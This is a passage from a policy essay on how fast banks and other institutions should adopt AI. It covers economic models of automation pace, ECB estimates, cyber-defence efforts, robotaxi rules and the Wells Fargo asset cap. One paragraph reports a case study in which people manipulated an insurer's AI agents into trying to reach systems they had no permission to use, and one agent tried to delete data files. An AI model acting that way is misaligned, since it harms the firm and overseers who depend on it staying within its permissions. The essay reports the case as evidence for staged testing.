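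The result depends on what other policies a government can use. If it could identify displaced workers and pay them directly, it would have no reason to slow the technology. Lehr and Restrepo consider this unrealistic, because a government can't easily tell a worker who lost a job to software from one who lost it for other reasons.

Their argument rests partly on fairness, since a dollar is worth more to someone who has just lost income. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, found a case for slowing down that does not. A firm deciding whether to automate weighs income at a future time t by:

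e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t) / u′(c_0)

Here u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes c, and ρ is again the discount rate. The firm's weight uses the consumption of people whose jobs are secure. A displaced worker's weight has the same form but uses her own consumption, which is low now and will recover later. If she can't borrow, a dollar today is worth far more to her than a dollar in ten years.

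The firm accepts losses now for later gains that a worker would consider too small. At an interest rate of 4%, $16 in ten years is worth about $10.80 today, so the firm would give up $10 now to get it. A worker who values a dollar in ten years at 50 cents today would refuse, because the same $16 is worth only $8 to her. Automation is therefore too fast even from the point of view of a government that does not want to redistribute income.

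Using figures for the American economy, Beraja and Zorzi calculated that half of the automation should take place over 22 years instead of 16. Displaced workers would gain 0.80% in welfare, while other workers would lose 0.19% and new generations would lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. In their 2022 working paper, they also found that slowing automation would raise overall welfare, but they estimated the gain at 4%, twenty times as much.

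The mechanism may also be weaker for language models than for robots or self-checkout machines. Beraja and Zorzi note that AI for language tends to affect skilled, better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. An accountant who loses her job to AI may be able to live on savings or a loan while she retrains, so rapid automation would harm her less.

### A queue for retraining

The two models above let each displaced worker move at a pace that doesn't depend on how many others are looking. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, a paper from November, adds a queue. Adoption follows the logistic curve from the first section and eventually automates 35% of work at any speed. Displaced workers need retraining, and the number who complete it each year is:

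M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

U is the number of people in the queue, and Z is the most people the system can handle in a year. If Z is 2.6% of the workforce, the average wait is about a year when 1% of the workforce is queuing and about two years when 5% is. People who expect a long wait may leave the labour force permanently, for example by retiring early.

Levy Yeyati compared two rollouts with the same endpoint.

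| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Years for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Share of the workforce displaced in the peak year | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Share of displaced workers who leave for good | 8% | 26% |

The faster rollout also delivers the productivity gains sooner, so it is not necessarily worse. It breaks even with the slower one when AI eventually raises labour productivity by 7.2%, or by 12.0% if the free time of people who leave work is given no value. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with two OECD scenarios, in which productivity rises by about 4.1% and 9.4%. The higher scenario would justify the faster rollout only if that free time is given value.

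Each firm also has a reason to adopt AI too fast, because it doesn't pay for making the retraining queue longer. One more worker displaced at the peak of the slow rollout costs the others who need retraining the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. For a worker displaced five years later, the cost is 0.46 years.

A shortage of retraining places creates the same problem as the shortage of AI reviewers at the bank, and speed again matters most when capacity is limited but not negligible. Doubling retraining capacity lowers the first break-even gain from 7.2% to 3.4%, and halving capacity raises it to 9.0%. But at the lowest capacity Levy Yeyati considered, it falls back to 7.6%, because so many people give up even in the slow rollout. Nobody has measured the real capacity, so the 26% is a scenario rather than a forecast.

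### Whether speed matters with capability fixed

These models differ in how well they support treating pace as separate from capability.

| Model | Source of the cost of speed | Does speed matter with capability fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adopting before any harm is known | Yes, if some adopters can't go back |
| Gans | The same, set against learning from use | Yes, but faster can be better |
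| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Scaling up before learning enough | Unclear, as "level" can mean either |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers who change jobs slowly | Yes, and slower technical progress would not help |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers who can't borrow | Yes |
| Levy Yeyati | Queues for retraining | Yes, with the final adoption level fixed too |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the falling probability of disaster is enough to spread adoption over decades, even without the continuing improvement in technology that they assume. Suppose the new technology is already 10% better than the old one and both then stop improving. With their other numbers unchanged, the first sector should adopt after about five years, half after 31 and all after 42.

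The learning models don't quite meet the first section's test because they let the final level of adoption vary. In these models, slow adoption helps because a country that discovers harm can stop. If the country would go on to full adoption whatever it learned, the knowledge would be worthless, and waiting would only shorten its exposure. A government that wants to slow AI adoption to learn must therefore be willing and able to act on bad news. Levy Yeyati's model fully meets the test, but the harm in it is lost work, not accidents or financial crises.

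The first three models all include harm that people can't easily undo and knowledge that arrives later, but they leave out much of what worries financial supervisors, including herding. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, each adopter adds its own damage whatever the others do, whereas the errors of a shared model grow roughly with the square of the share using it. If the damage of 70 in the example grew that way, adopting AI in about 36% of institutions would be worthwhile even with no learning, while full adoption would still lose money. The best policy would then limit the level of adoption rather than its speed. A pilot would also be less informative, because the damage at 10% adoption would be 0.7 instead of 7 and much easier to overlook.

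These models also leave out reviewers. In the models, harm becomes known automatically, but in practice somebody has to notice it. If a country's reviewers would catch the harm less than two-thirds of the time, full adoption in the second row of the example would no longer be worthwhile, even with the same AI and the same harm. Gans's argument for speed therefore depends on review capacity growing along with adoption.

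The models also leave out rival countries. A country that waits while another adopts may lose business to it. In the first row of the example, waiting remains the best choice unless falling behind costs more than 4, or 40% of what a safe system earns in a period. In the second row, a rival's haste helps the country that waits, because that country can watch the results and then expect 8 instead of 4. This holds only if the rival publishes its failures and AI would fail in much the same way in both countries.

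## What slow adoption costs and when it adds risk

A country that waits for others to try AI first goes without its benefits while it waits. In the Swedish breast screening trial, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. A region that screens 100,000 women a year and puts off a similar system for one year would miss about 140 cancers. Some would turn up later, when they may be harder to treat.

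Opponents of slowing down also argue that attackers won't wait for banks to catch up, and that holding back the use of AI may only lead to a bigger shock later.

### What Europe could lose

The European Central Bank has emphasized the economic case for adopting AI quickly. In November 2025, its president warned in *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025) that Europe, which had been slow to adopt the last digital technologies, risked missing the wave of AI adoption. She said European productivity growth could be about 1.3 percentage points a year higher if AI follows the path of electricity in the 1920s, or closer to 0.8 points higher if it follows the American digital boom of the late 1990s.

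Lagarde was warning of a danger, not reporting a measured loss. In the same speech she said that European firms were adopting generative AI on a similar scale to American ones. In February 2026 she told the European Parliament that Europe was "equally benefiting" from the productivity gains (van Gaal, 2026, *EU not 'lagging' US in AI-productivity gains, Lagarde tells MEPs*).

The ECB's newer estimates are much lower. In staff scenarios that Lane presented in March 2026, fast adoption adds 0.3–0.4 points a year over a decade and slow adoption about 0.2. On 4 December, the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, gave the same range for fast adoption and put the gain from slower adoption at roughly half that (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*). Lagarde's figure of up to 4% over ten years, in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce*, is probably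 the same estimate expressed as a total.

The scenarios come close to holding capability fixed. They assume that AI can help with 40–60% of the economy and raises productivity by 40% in the tasks it helps with, however fast it spreads. But in the slow scenario 40% of employees use AI after ten years, whereas in the fast one the share reaches 40% after three years and keeps rising. Some of the productivity lost in the slow scenario therefore comes from fewer employees using AI at the end of the decade, not just from later adoption.

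More than half of euro area workers now use AI in their jobs, according to Stanciuc, so the slow scenario is already out of date as a description of use. It may still be the better guide to productivity. Lane reported that two-thirds of firms in an ECB survey had employees who used AI, but only 7% of firms used it significantly.

The cost of delay also depends on whether Europe catches up. Suppose fast adoption raises output by 3.5% after ten years and slow adoption raises it by half as much. If Europe adopts slowly but catches up over the following ten years, it loses about 18% of one year's output in total. If it never catches up, it loses at least 1.75% of its output every year.

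These numbers could be far off. Lane cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, and Goldman Sachs's estimate of around 1.5 percentage points a year. Halving the gain would leave output about 0.3% lower after ten years on the first estimate and 7–8% lower on the second.

Limiting particular uses of AI would cost much less than slowing adoption across the whole economy. Suppose a supervisor slows AI only in lending and trading decisions, and these account for 5% of the gains. On the ECB's figures, halving the gain there would cost a total of about 0.44% of one year's output over the decade. If a financial crisis costs 10% of a year's output, the limit has to lower the chance of a crisis during that decade by 4.4 percentage points to pay for itself, which would be hard for a rule about software to achieve. If a crisis costs 50%, a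 reduction of 0.9 points is enough.

Fast adoption carries its own risks when the supplier is abroad. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic cut off customers in Europe and elsewhere from two of its leading models in June 2026 to comply with a US export-control order, and access did not return until July. A European bank that had built its lending around one of these models would have needed its old system for those weeks. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that Vujčić still argues Europe must not delay adoption because of its strategic dependence.

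### Attackers don't wait

A bank that keeps its security practices the same can become less safe as attackers get faster. Suppose a software company releases a patch that fixes a security flaw, and a bank takes 30 days to install it. Attackers can study the patch to work out what the flaw was. If that takes them 40 days, the bank will have installed the patch before they finish. If an AI model cuts the work to two days, the bank is exposed for 28 days. Installing the patch within five days would reduce the exposure to three days.

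Breeden warned in her June speech that attackers can reverse engineer patches in this way. She wants fast patching across the financial sector, its main technology suppliers, and energy and telecoms networks. Holding back the most advanced models gives only limited protection, because freely downloadable models may trail them by four to eight months and attackers can get around their safeguards.

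Defences are also uneven. The International Monetary Fund's financial counsellor, Adrian (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* that the most sophisticated firms have the models, infrastructure and specialists to respond to AI-assisted attacks, but smaller institutions and firms in countries with less technology may not. Attackers often look for the least protected institution, so a small bank with slow defences can endanger the larger ones that exchange payments with it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt AI too fast because others bear part of the damage. The same reasoning implies that banks will adopt defensive AI too slowly, because a bank that bears only part of the damage from a breach will spend too little on preventing it.

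In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, to give them time to repair their systems before models with similar skills became common. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

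The project therefore combined fast adoption for defence with slow adoption for everything else. It could also have widened the gap that worries Adrian, because JPMorgan Chase had the model and most small banks did not. Small banks still benefit, though, when their suppliers fix shared software.

Finding software flaws was much easier than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, and the projects had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

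The gap has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's public figures for 8 September and 2 November. Findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, but those marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217. That is about 215 new findings a day and about one fix every four days.

Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate findings (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, checked 34 reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

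The public count probably understates how useful the project is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the count omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, so the danger may have been smaller than the launch suggested.

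Still, buying AI that finds flaws does little for a bank's security until somebody fixes those flaws. Breeden estimates that freely downloadable models could match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. If so, defenders have already used most of their head start, and the number of people who can check and write patches now matters more than the number of organisations that have the model.

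Faster patching also carries a risk, because a faulty patch can spread as quickly as a good one. In 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes. If it had first tested the update on a few machines for two hours, most of its customers would have avoided the crash, and attackers would have gained only two extra hours. Banks can also prepare without adopting AI faster. The ECB has tested 109 banks against a severe AI-powered cyberattack, and the banks have dealt with most of the weaknesses it found, according to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026).

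### A different pace for each use

Adrian ended his speech by saying that policymakers' task is "not to slow innovation" but to make sure that strong governance and effective supervision accompany it. But his examples suggest that banks should adopt AI faster for some purposes than for others.

| Use | What AI could improve | What worries Adrian |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Loan officers' productivity and access to credit | How models behave when defaults rise |
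| Trading | The speed of developing and testing strategies | Fast automated trading in markets that lack circuit breakers |
| Risk management | Detection of fraud and cyber weaknesses | Attackers with better tools, and institutions that can't keep up |

Adrian says that the real test of AI in lending will come "through the cycle", meaning in a downturn as well as in good times. A bank that adopts faster in a boom learns little about how its credit model will perform in a downturn. Delay is riskier in defending against cyberattacks, because attackers test the bank every day and waiting leaves it exposed. A bank could install security patches within days, have AI look for suspicious payments this year, and keep human loan officers in charge until its credit model has been through a recession.

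Adrian does not recommend a limit on speed, and might reply that good supervision makes one unnecessary. But APRA found that checks on AI often lagged behind its deployment even at Australia's largest financial institutions, which makes that reply less convincing.

Defensive and lending uses are not entirely separate. A defensive system that can freeze payments may do as much damage as a lending model when it fails, and a bank may buy both from one supplier. A product sold as security software isn't automatically safe to adopt quickly, so supervisors would have to look at what each system can do to customers.

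### Whether delay stores up change

Suppose regulators keep AI out of banks for three years while the models improve, then lift the restriction. Banks would start with much more powerful systems than they would have three years earlier, and their staff would never have worked with the weaker ones.

OpenAI made the best-known version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman argued that releasing increasingly powerful systems one after another is better than a sudden transition because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the systems and adapt to them. He also thought that starting early would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could later use for a sudden leap in capability.

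Critics objected to both parts. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, discussed the worry that OpenAI's releases were drawing competitors into a race, which would leave everyone less time to adapt. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for technologies that had advanced suddenly after a pause and found no clear case. But he studied pauses in development. If only the use of AI slows, the better models already exist, and banks can adopt them as soon as the rule changes.

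An example shows when waiting makes the jump bigger. Suppose a bank uses a model that can complete software tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the recent rate Breeden cited. The table shows the largest single increase in task length the bank has to absorb.

| What the bank does | Models keep improving | Models stop improving after one year |
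|---|---|---|
| Updates every four months | 2 times | 2 times |
| Updates once a year | 8 times | 8 times |
| Waits three years, then takes the newest model | 512 times | 8 times |
| Waits three years, then moves up one doubling at a time | 2 times | 2 times |

In the third row, the bank jumps from one-hour tasks to 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. The disruption needn't be 512 times as large, since task length is only a rough guide to how much a model changes at a bank. Waiting three years instead of one makes the jump bigger only if models keep improving and the bank goes straight to the newest model.

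In the last row, the bank avoids the jump by catching up gradually. If it moves up one doubling a month, it needs a year to reach the newest model, because the models are still improving. If it needs four months to get used to each doubling, it stays nine doublings behind. Competitors would then put it under heavy pressure to skip steps.

Releasing models in small steps helps only if someone learns from each release. The Australian lender that took ten months to discover that its credit model was a "black box" would have gone through two more updates in that time. At that speed, an institution gets hardly any practice in judging the models it receives.

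Banks can also practise using AI without depending on it. A bank that runs each new model alongside its old system, with loan officers still making the decisions, gets used to the models as they improve. As Gans argues, some harms appear only in wide use, so the bank can't learn everything this way, but a later switch will be less abrupt. Anthropic similarly planned to try new safeguards on a Claude Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview before offering Mythos-class models widely. A developer can therefore release systems step by step while holding back the most dangerous one.

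### Slowing down alone

A bank that accepts all this may still be afraid to slow down while its rivals speed up. There is some evidence that rivals influence each other. Research that Lagarde cited in August 2026 found that a company's expected AI investment rate rose by around 0.6 percentage points for every extra percentage point in the share of domestic competitors it believed were investing in AI (Cyprus Mail, *Lagarde says Europe must scale up to revive long-term growth*, 2026).

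This gives a bank good reason not to slow down alone, but it is a poor argument against a limit on all banks. If every domestic bank must introduce AI lending more slowly, none loses customers to a faster domestic rival. The same research found that the competitive effect largely stops at national borders, which suggests a country has more room to slow down than a single firm. Lagarde wants to remove barriers within Europe so that competitive pressure applies across the continent. That would probably speed up adoption, and it would make it harder for one member state to set its own pace.

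Countries still compete over productivity and military power, and none can slow attackers by slowing AI adoption at its own banks. "We cannot stop artificial intelligence", Lagarde said in Venice in June, calling for international governance modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation agreements, according to The Next Web. Such agreements would mainly restrict who has dangerous capabilities, so they would leave open how quickly a bank should hand its mortgage decisions to a model it is allowed to use.

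For lending, a national rule can work even without a worldwide agreement. Under the Basel rules, when a country raises its countercyclical buffer, banks from other participating countries must also hold the extra capital against their loans there. Authorities could apply the same principle to AI by basing a limit on where the borrower lives. AI adoption in trading is harder for one country to slow, because a fund can often run the same model from an office abroad and send its orders to the same market.

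## How limits on the speed of deployment would work

A deployment rate limit caps how fast the use of AI may grow, however capable the models are. Suppose a supervisor bars each bank from adding more than 20 AI uses a month to its lending business. She has to define a "use", decide who counts them, choose the limit, say what would persuade her to raise it, and set a penalty for exceeding it.

The hardest part of setting a limit is probably defining what counts as a new use of AI. Some banks build one AI agent and reuse it across the business, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June. If a bank uses such an agent for thirty tasks, a supervisor could record one new use or thirty, depending on whether it counts agents or tasks. Counting the decisions that AI makes or shapes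 would track the risk more closely, but the bank would have to log every one of them.

Banks would probably count their own AI uses, since nobody else can see most of them. The Financial Stability Board describes large international banks that record the purpose, risk rating and approvals of each use in a central inventory. Some banks with less AI rely on spreadsheets. ASIC found a firm whose register was missing some of its models, so a supervisor would have to check the count. Suppliers could help, because their billing records show which banks use their models, but they can't count the users of a model that anyone can download for free.

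A ceiling of 20 new uses a month leaves a small lender plenty of room but tightly restricts a very large one. A ceiling on percentage growth favors large banks. At 50% a year, a bank with ten uses may add five, while a bank with 1,000 may add 500. The supervisor could instead cap the backlog, for example by allowing no more than 50 unreviewed uses at any time. A bank could then add uses as fast as it could review them, and could speed up by hiring more reviewers.

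The fine has to be larger than what the bank gains by breaking the rule. If an extra use earns $1,000 a month and runs for a year before an inspection, the bank gains $12,000. If inspectors catch only one such use in three, the fine has to exceed $36,000, or breaking the rule still pays on average.

Hardly anyone has published a proposal for a numerical cap on how fast institutions may adopt AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit comes closest, but they don't suggest a number. ASIC's position that firms should have adequate governance before they deploy AI would work as a cap if anyone enforced it. The best evidence on how such limits work therefore comes from rules governments wrote for other purposes.

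### A yearly quota for unusual cars

US safety standards for cars assume a human driver, so a company that builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption. If it gets one, the law lets it sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in any 12 months. This cap limits the pace of deployment, because a maker's exempted fleet can keep growing, but only by up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

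In July 2026 regulators cleared Zoox, which Amazon owns, to run some robotaxis without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

Congress has tried for years to raise the limit. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have allowed 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 after that, but the Senate never passed it. Because the limit would have risen on a fixed schedule, a maker whose first cars did badly would have got the same increase as one whose cars did well.

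More recently, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for car safety, drafted a bill to raise the cap to 90,000 a year, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. In February 2026 he introduced a broader bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026*. The version his committee passed included no major provisions on autonomous vehicles, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June. So the cap was still 2,500 when Zoox won its exemption.

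The quota has mattered less than one might expect from its size, because it covers only exempted vehicles. None of the nearly 4,000 robotaxis that Waymo recalled in June 2026 counted toward it, since they have ordinary steering wheels and pedals. A driverless car with a steering wheel is presumably about as risky as one without, but the rule depends on that hardware and so misses most of the growth in driverless driving.

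Manufacturers may also be able to avoid a quota by certifying their own vehicles. Zoox asked for permission, whereas Tesla itself certified that up to 1,000 of its Cybercabs met the standards, a decision NHTSA is now investigating (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). The quota would have allowed 1,000 cars anyway, but if Tesla's certification stands, the quota would not apply to the next 10,000 either.

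The government could make the quota apply to fewer cars without changing the limit of 2,500. In June the US transport department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only for autonomous driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). With each such change to a standard, fewer cars need an exemption. A cap on "high-risk" AI in banks would have the same weakness, because whoever defines "high-risk" also controls how much the cap covers.

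### California's permits and the freeway ban

California requires driverless car companies to complete two phases of testing before they can apply to run a commercial service. Under the rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests first with a safety driver in the car and then without a driver. An ordinary-sized car must cover 50,000 miles in each phase.

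The mileage rule barely slows a large company. A fleet of 500 cars that each drive 100 miles a day finishes a phase in one day, while a start-up with five cars needs 100 days. Meeting the rule is also weak evidence of safety. American police record about two crashes per million miles, so average drivers would have about 0.2 crashes in 100,000 miles. A company with no crashes over that distance could still have a true rate as high as 30 per million miles, at the 95% confidence level.

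The DMV's judgement matters more. Companies must submit a "safety case", a document with evidence on at least 14 topics, and the DMV has broad discretion to decide whether it is sufficient, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The law firm adds that seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, require a modified permit, with more mileage and more documents. Banks have no equivalent requirement, so an AI tool whose role changes after its review may never be reviewed again.

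The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions. From 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo, the state's largest operator, from running driverless cars on California freeways. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

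California's order banning Waymo from freeways took effect five days after the second incident and let rides on city streets continue. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, to "evaluate our performance". But the ban limited the level of deployment rather than its speed, since it cut one use to zero. California had let freeway service grow and reacted when problems occurred.

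It was also the second attempt. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents in May. Waymo paused freeway rides that month, filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and resumed them later in the year. The conditions for resuming were evidently too weak, or nobody tested them well enough.

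This time the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has set no timetable and published no numerical standard. If the standard were that cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, the DMV would need to see about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the cars met it. Waymo can collect this evidence during the ban because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A ban that also stopped supervised testing would prevent the company from gathering the evidence that could get the ban lifted.

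The ban may also make some trips less safe. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and some of its freeway passengers will now travel with a human driver instead. But that figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about freeways, and it doesn't resolve the DMV's concern about people working in construction zones.

### Seven years at Wells Fargo

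In February 2018, after the scandal over unauthorised accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, citing weak governance and risk management. The order capped the bank's total assets, averaged over two quarters, at about $1.95 trillion. The cap would stay until the bank had improved its controls to the Fed's satisfaction and outside reviewers had checked them.

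Assets were easy to count because banks already report them every quarter under detailed accounting rules. No comparable figure exists for AI. But assets were only a proxy for the problem, since a bank can mistreat customers without growing, and it can grow in businesses that need few assets, such as advising on mergers.

Management first expected the cap to last about a year. The Fed lifted it in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, and in that time JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion. It is hard to tell how much the cap improved Wells Fargo. The threat of staying small gave executives a strong reason to fix the bank's controls, yet in December 2022 a consumer regulator still ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and accounts. (Some of that conduct dated from before the cap.)

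In April 2020 the Fed also let the bank exclude certain emergency loans to small businesses from the cap, because the cap would have restricted help during the pandemic. An AI cap might need a similar exception for software that defends against cyberattacks.

| | Exempted vehicles | California driverless cars | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Vehicles sold under an exemption | Test miles, then where and how the cars drive | Total assets |
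| Who counts | The maker | The company, which reports to the DMV | The bank, in its regular reports |
| Ceiling | 2,500 per maker a year | No commercial service before testing; later limits as needed | Assets at the end of 2017 |
| What raises it | An act of Congress | The DMV's approval of each stage | The Fed's approval of better controls |
| Penalty | Fines for selling cars that break the standards | Restriction or loss of the permit | Further orders and fines |
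| Limits pace or level | Pace | Mostly the order of steps | Level |

The Fed's restriction on Wells Fargo is probably the most useful model for limiting AI deployment in banks. The Fed found that the bank's controls had failed and stopped its growth until they improved, which did not require working out a safe growth rate for every bank. A supervisor could similarly forbid the Australian lender with the "black box" credit model from adding any AI uses until it had listed and rated its ten existing ones.

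### Tools that act on something else

Many rules that people describe as slowing AI do not limit the pace of integration. Trading halts and kill switches, for example, act on operating speed. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during the day stops share trading for 15 minutes. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In California, local officials can declare an emergency zone, and a company that operates self-driving cars must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

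A fund can install a new AI trading system every week without breaking any of these rules. Tools such as kill switches still affect how useful a rate limit would be, because people have less reason to adopt AI slowly if they can stop harm quickly. But a kill switch is little help to a bank that can no longer do the work without the AI.

Cecchetti and colleagues' proposals for the European Systemic Risk Board mostly act on incentives and resilience. They include adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, improving circuit breakers, requiring more transparency, and making suppliers and users of AI bear more of the risk. A bank that had to hold extra capital against its AI systems might adopt them more slowly, but the rule would not set a maximum speed.

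The FSB's 12 sound practices are voluntary and deal with governance. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final versions, which the FSB published on 15 October. Four concern the whole organisation, such as ensuring that senior leaders oversee AI and that responsibilities are clear. The other eight cover the stages of a single AI use, from risk assessment and data to human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers.

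The June draft comes closest to addressing pace where it covers the decision whether to adopt an AI technology "and at what scale". It also suggests staged approvals, in which a bank first experiments under supervision and then runs a pilot. One of the board's case studies shows why this might help. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Without that testing, the insurer might not have discovered the problem until an attacker exploited it.

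A bank's directors could use these practices to set their own speed limit, but they are not required to. When the Financial Stability Board (2026) announced the draft, it said the practices were not meant "to influence business decisions in adopting a certain AI technology". The draft mentions banks that have set adoption targets, which put pressure on staff to adopt AI faster. It also warns that a bank without AI may be worse at managing risks such as fraud. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, welcomed that warning and asked that the practices not become prescriptive requirements.

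Taxes on automation work by raising the price of adoption. Bill Gates suggested in a 2017 interview that governments could tax robots, partly to slow their adoption while communities adjusted, and Lehr and Restrepo's temporary tax has the same purpose. With a tax, the government knows the most a firm will pay to adopt but not how fast adoption will happen, whereas a cap sets the speed but may be very expensive.

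The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a cap tends to work better than a fee when harm rises steeply with quantity. This applies to a bank whose reviewers can handle 20 new AI uses a month, because any use beyond the twentieth has to wait for review. If the supervisor knows the harm better than the capacity, she could charge a fee for each month that a use runs without review. At $500 a month, the bank would keep the unreviewed uses that earn more than that and delay the rest.

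Other proposals would limit how fast capability grows. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on how far their models may surpass people, and go beyond each limit only after proving that their safeguards are good enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

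Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

This plan has the same parts as a deployment cap, including a measure that people can dispute and a condition for raising the limit. But it would leave institutions free to adopt a permitted model as fast as they liked. A thousand banks could switch to it within a month without any company exceeding a limit. A deployment cap, by contrast, would let laboratories build anything as long as few institutions used it.

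### What a cap costs

The bank has 1,000 planned AI uses and a team that can review 20 a month. If it adopts them all in ten months, it accumulates 20,000 unreviewed use-months. A cap of 20 adoptions a month would prevent all of these, but the bank would also lose 20,000 use-months of service, because all the extra use in the faster rollout is unreviewed.

If b is the value of one use-month and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed use-month, then:

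Gain from the cap = 20,000 × (h − b)

The cap is worthwhile only if h is greater than b, meaning that an unreviewed use does more harm than good on average. In the earlier example, a use-month was worth $1,000, and unreviewed uses caused one accident per 1,000 use-months. The cap then prevents 20 accidents but loses $20 million of service, so it breaks even if an accident costs $1 million.

A bank that paid for all its accidents would slow down without a rule whenever h exceeded b, so the case for a rule depends on harm to others. Suppose an accident costs $1.5 million, of which the bank bears only $500,000 and customers and other banks bear the rest. The bank's expected cost is $500 per unreviewed use-month and its benefit is $1,000, so it adopts in ten months. Society loses $30 million in accidents and gains $20 million in service, so the cap would be worth $10 million.

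The calculation changes when some uses are much more dangerous than others. Suppose that an average accident costs society only $500,000, and that 100 of the 1,000 uses again account for 80% of the harm. Each month that one of these 100 uses runs without review then costs an average of $4,000, compared with about $111 for any other use. As before, reviews prevent four in five accidents. The table compares two rules with adopting all the uses in ten months and reviewing them in order of arrival.

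| Rule | Service lost | Harm avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add no more than 20 uses a month | $20 million | $10 million | −$10 million |
| No cap, but review the 100 dangerous uses first | 0 | $6.2 million | +$6.2 million |

The general cap fails because it mostly delays harmless uses. Reviewing the dangerous uses first causes no loss of service, because the team can keep up with them. Even if the bank wrongly classes 20 of the 100 dangerous uses as minor, it still avoids about $4.9 million of harm.

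A cap becomes worthwhile when dangerous uses alone are deployed faster than the team can review them. If the team could review only five uses a month, the 100 dangerous uses would accumulate 500 unreviewed use-months even if it reviewed them first. Capping deployment of dangerous uses at five a month would give up $500,000 of service and avoid $2 million of harm. So it makes sense to cap a short list of dangerous uses at institutions with few reviewers, such as automated lending at a small bank.

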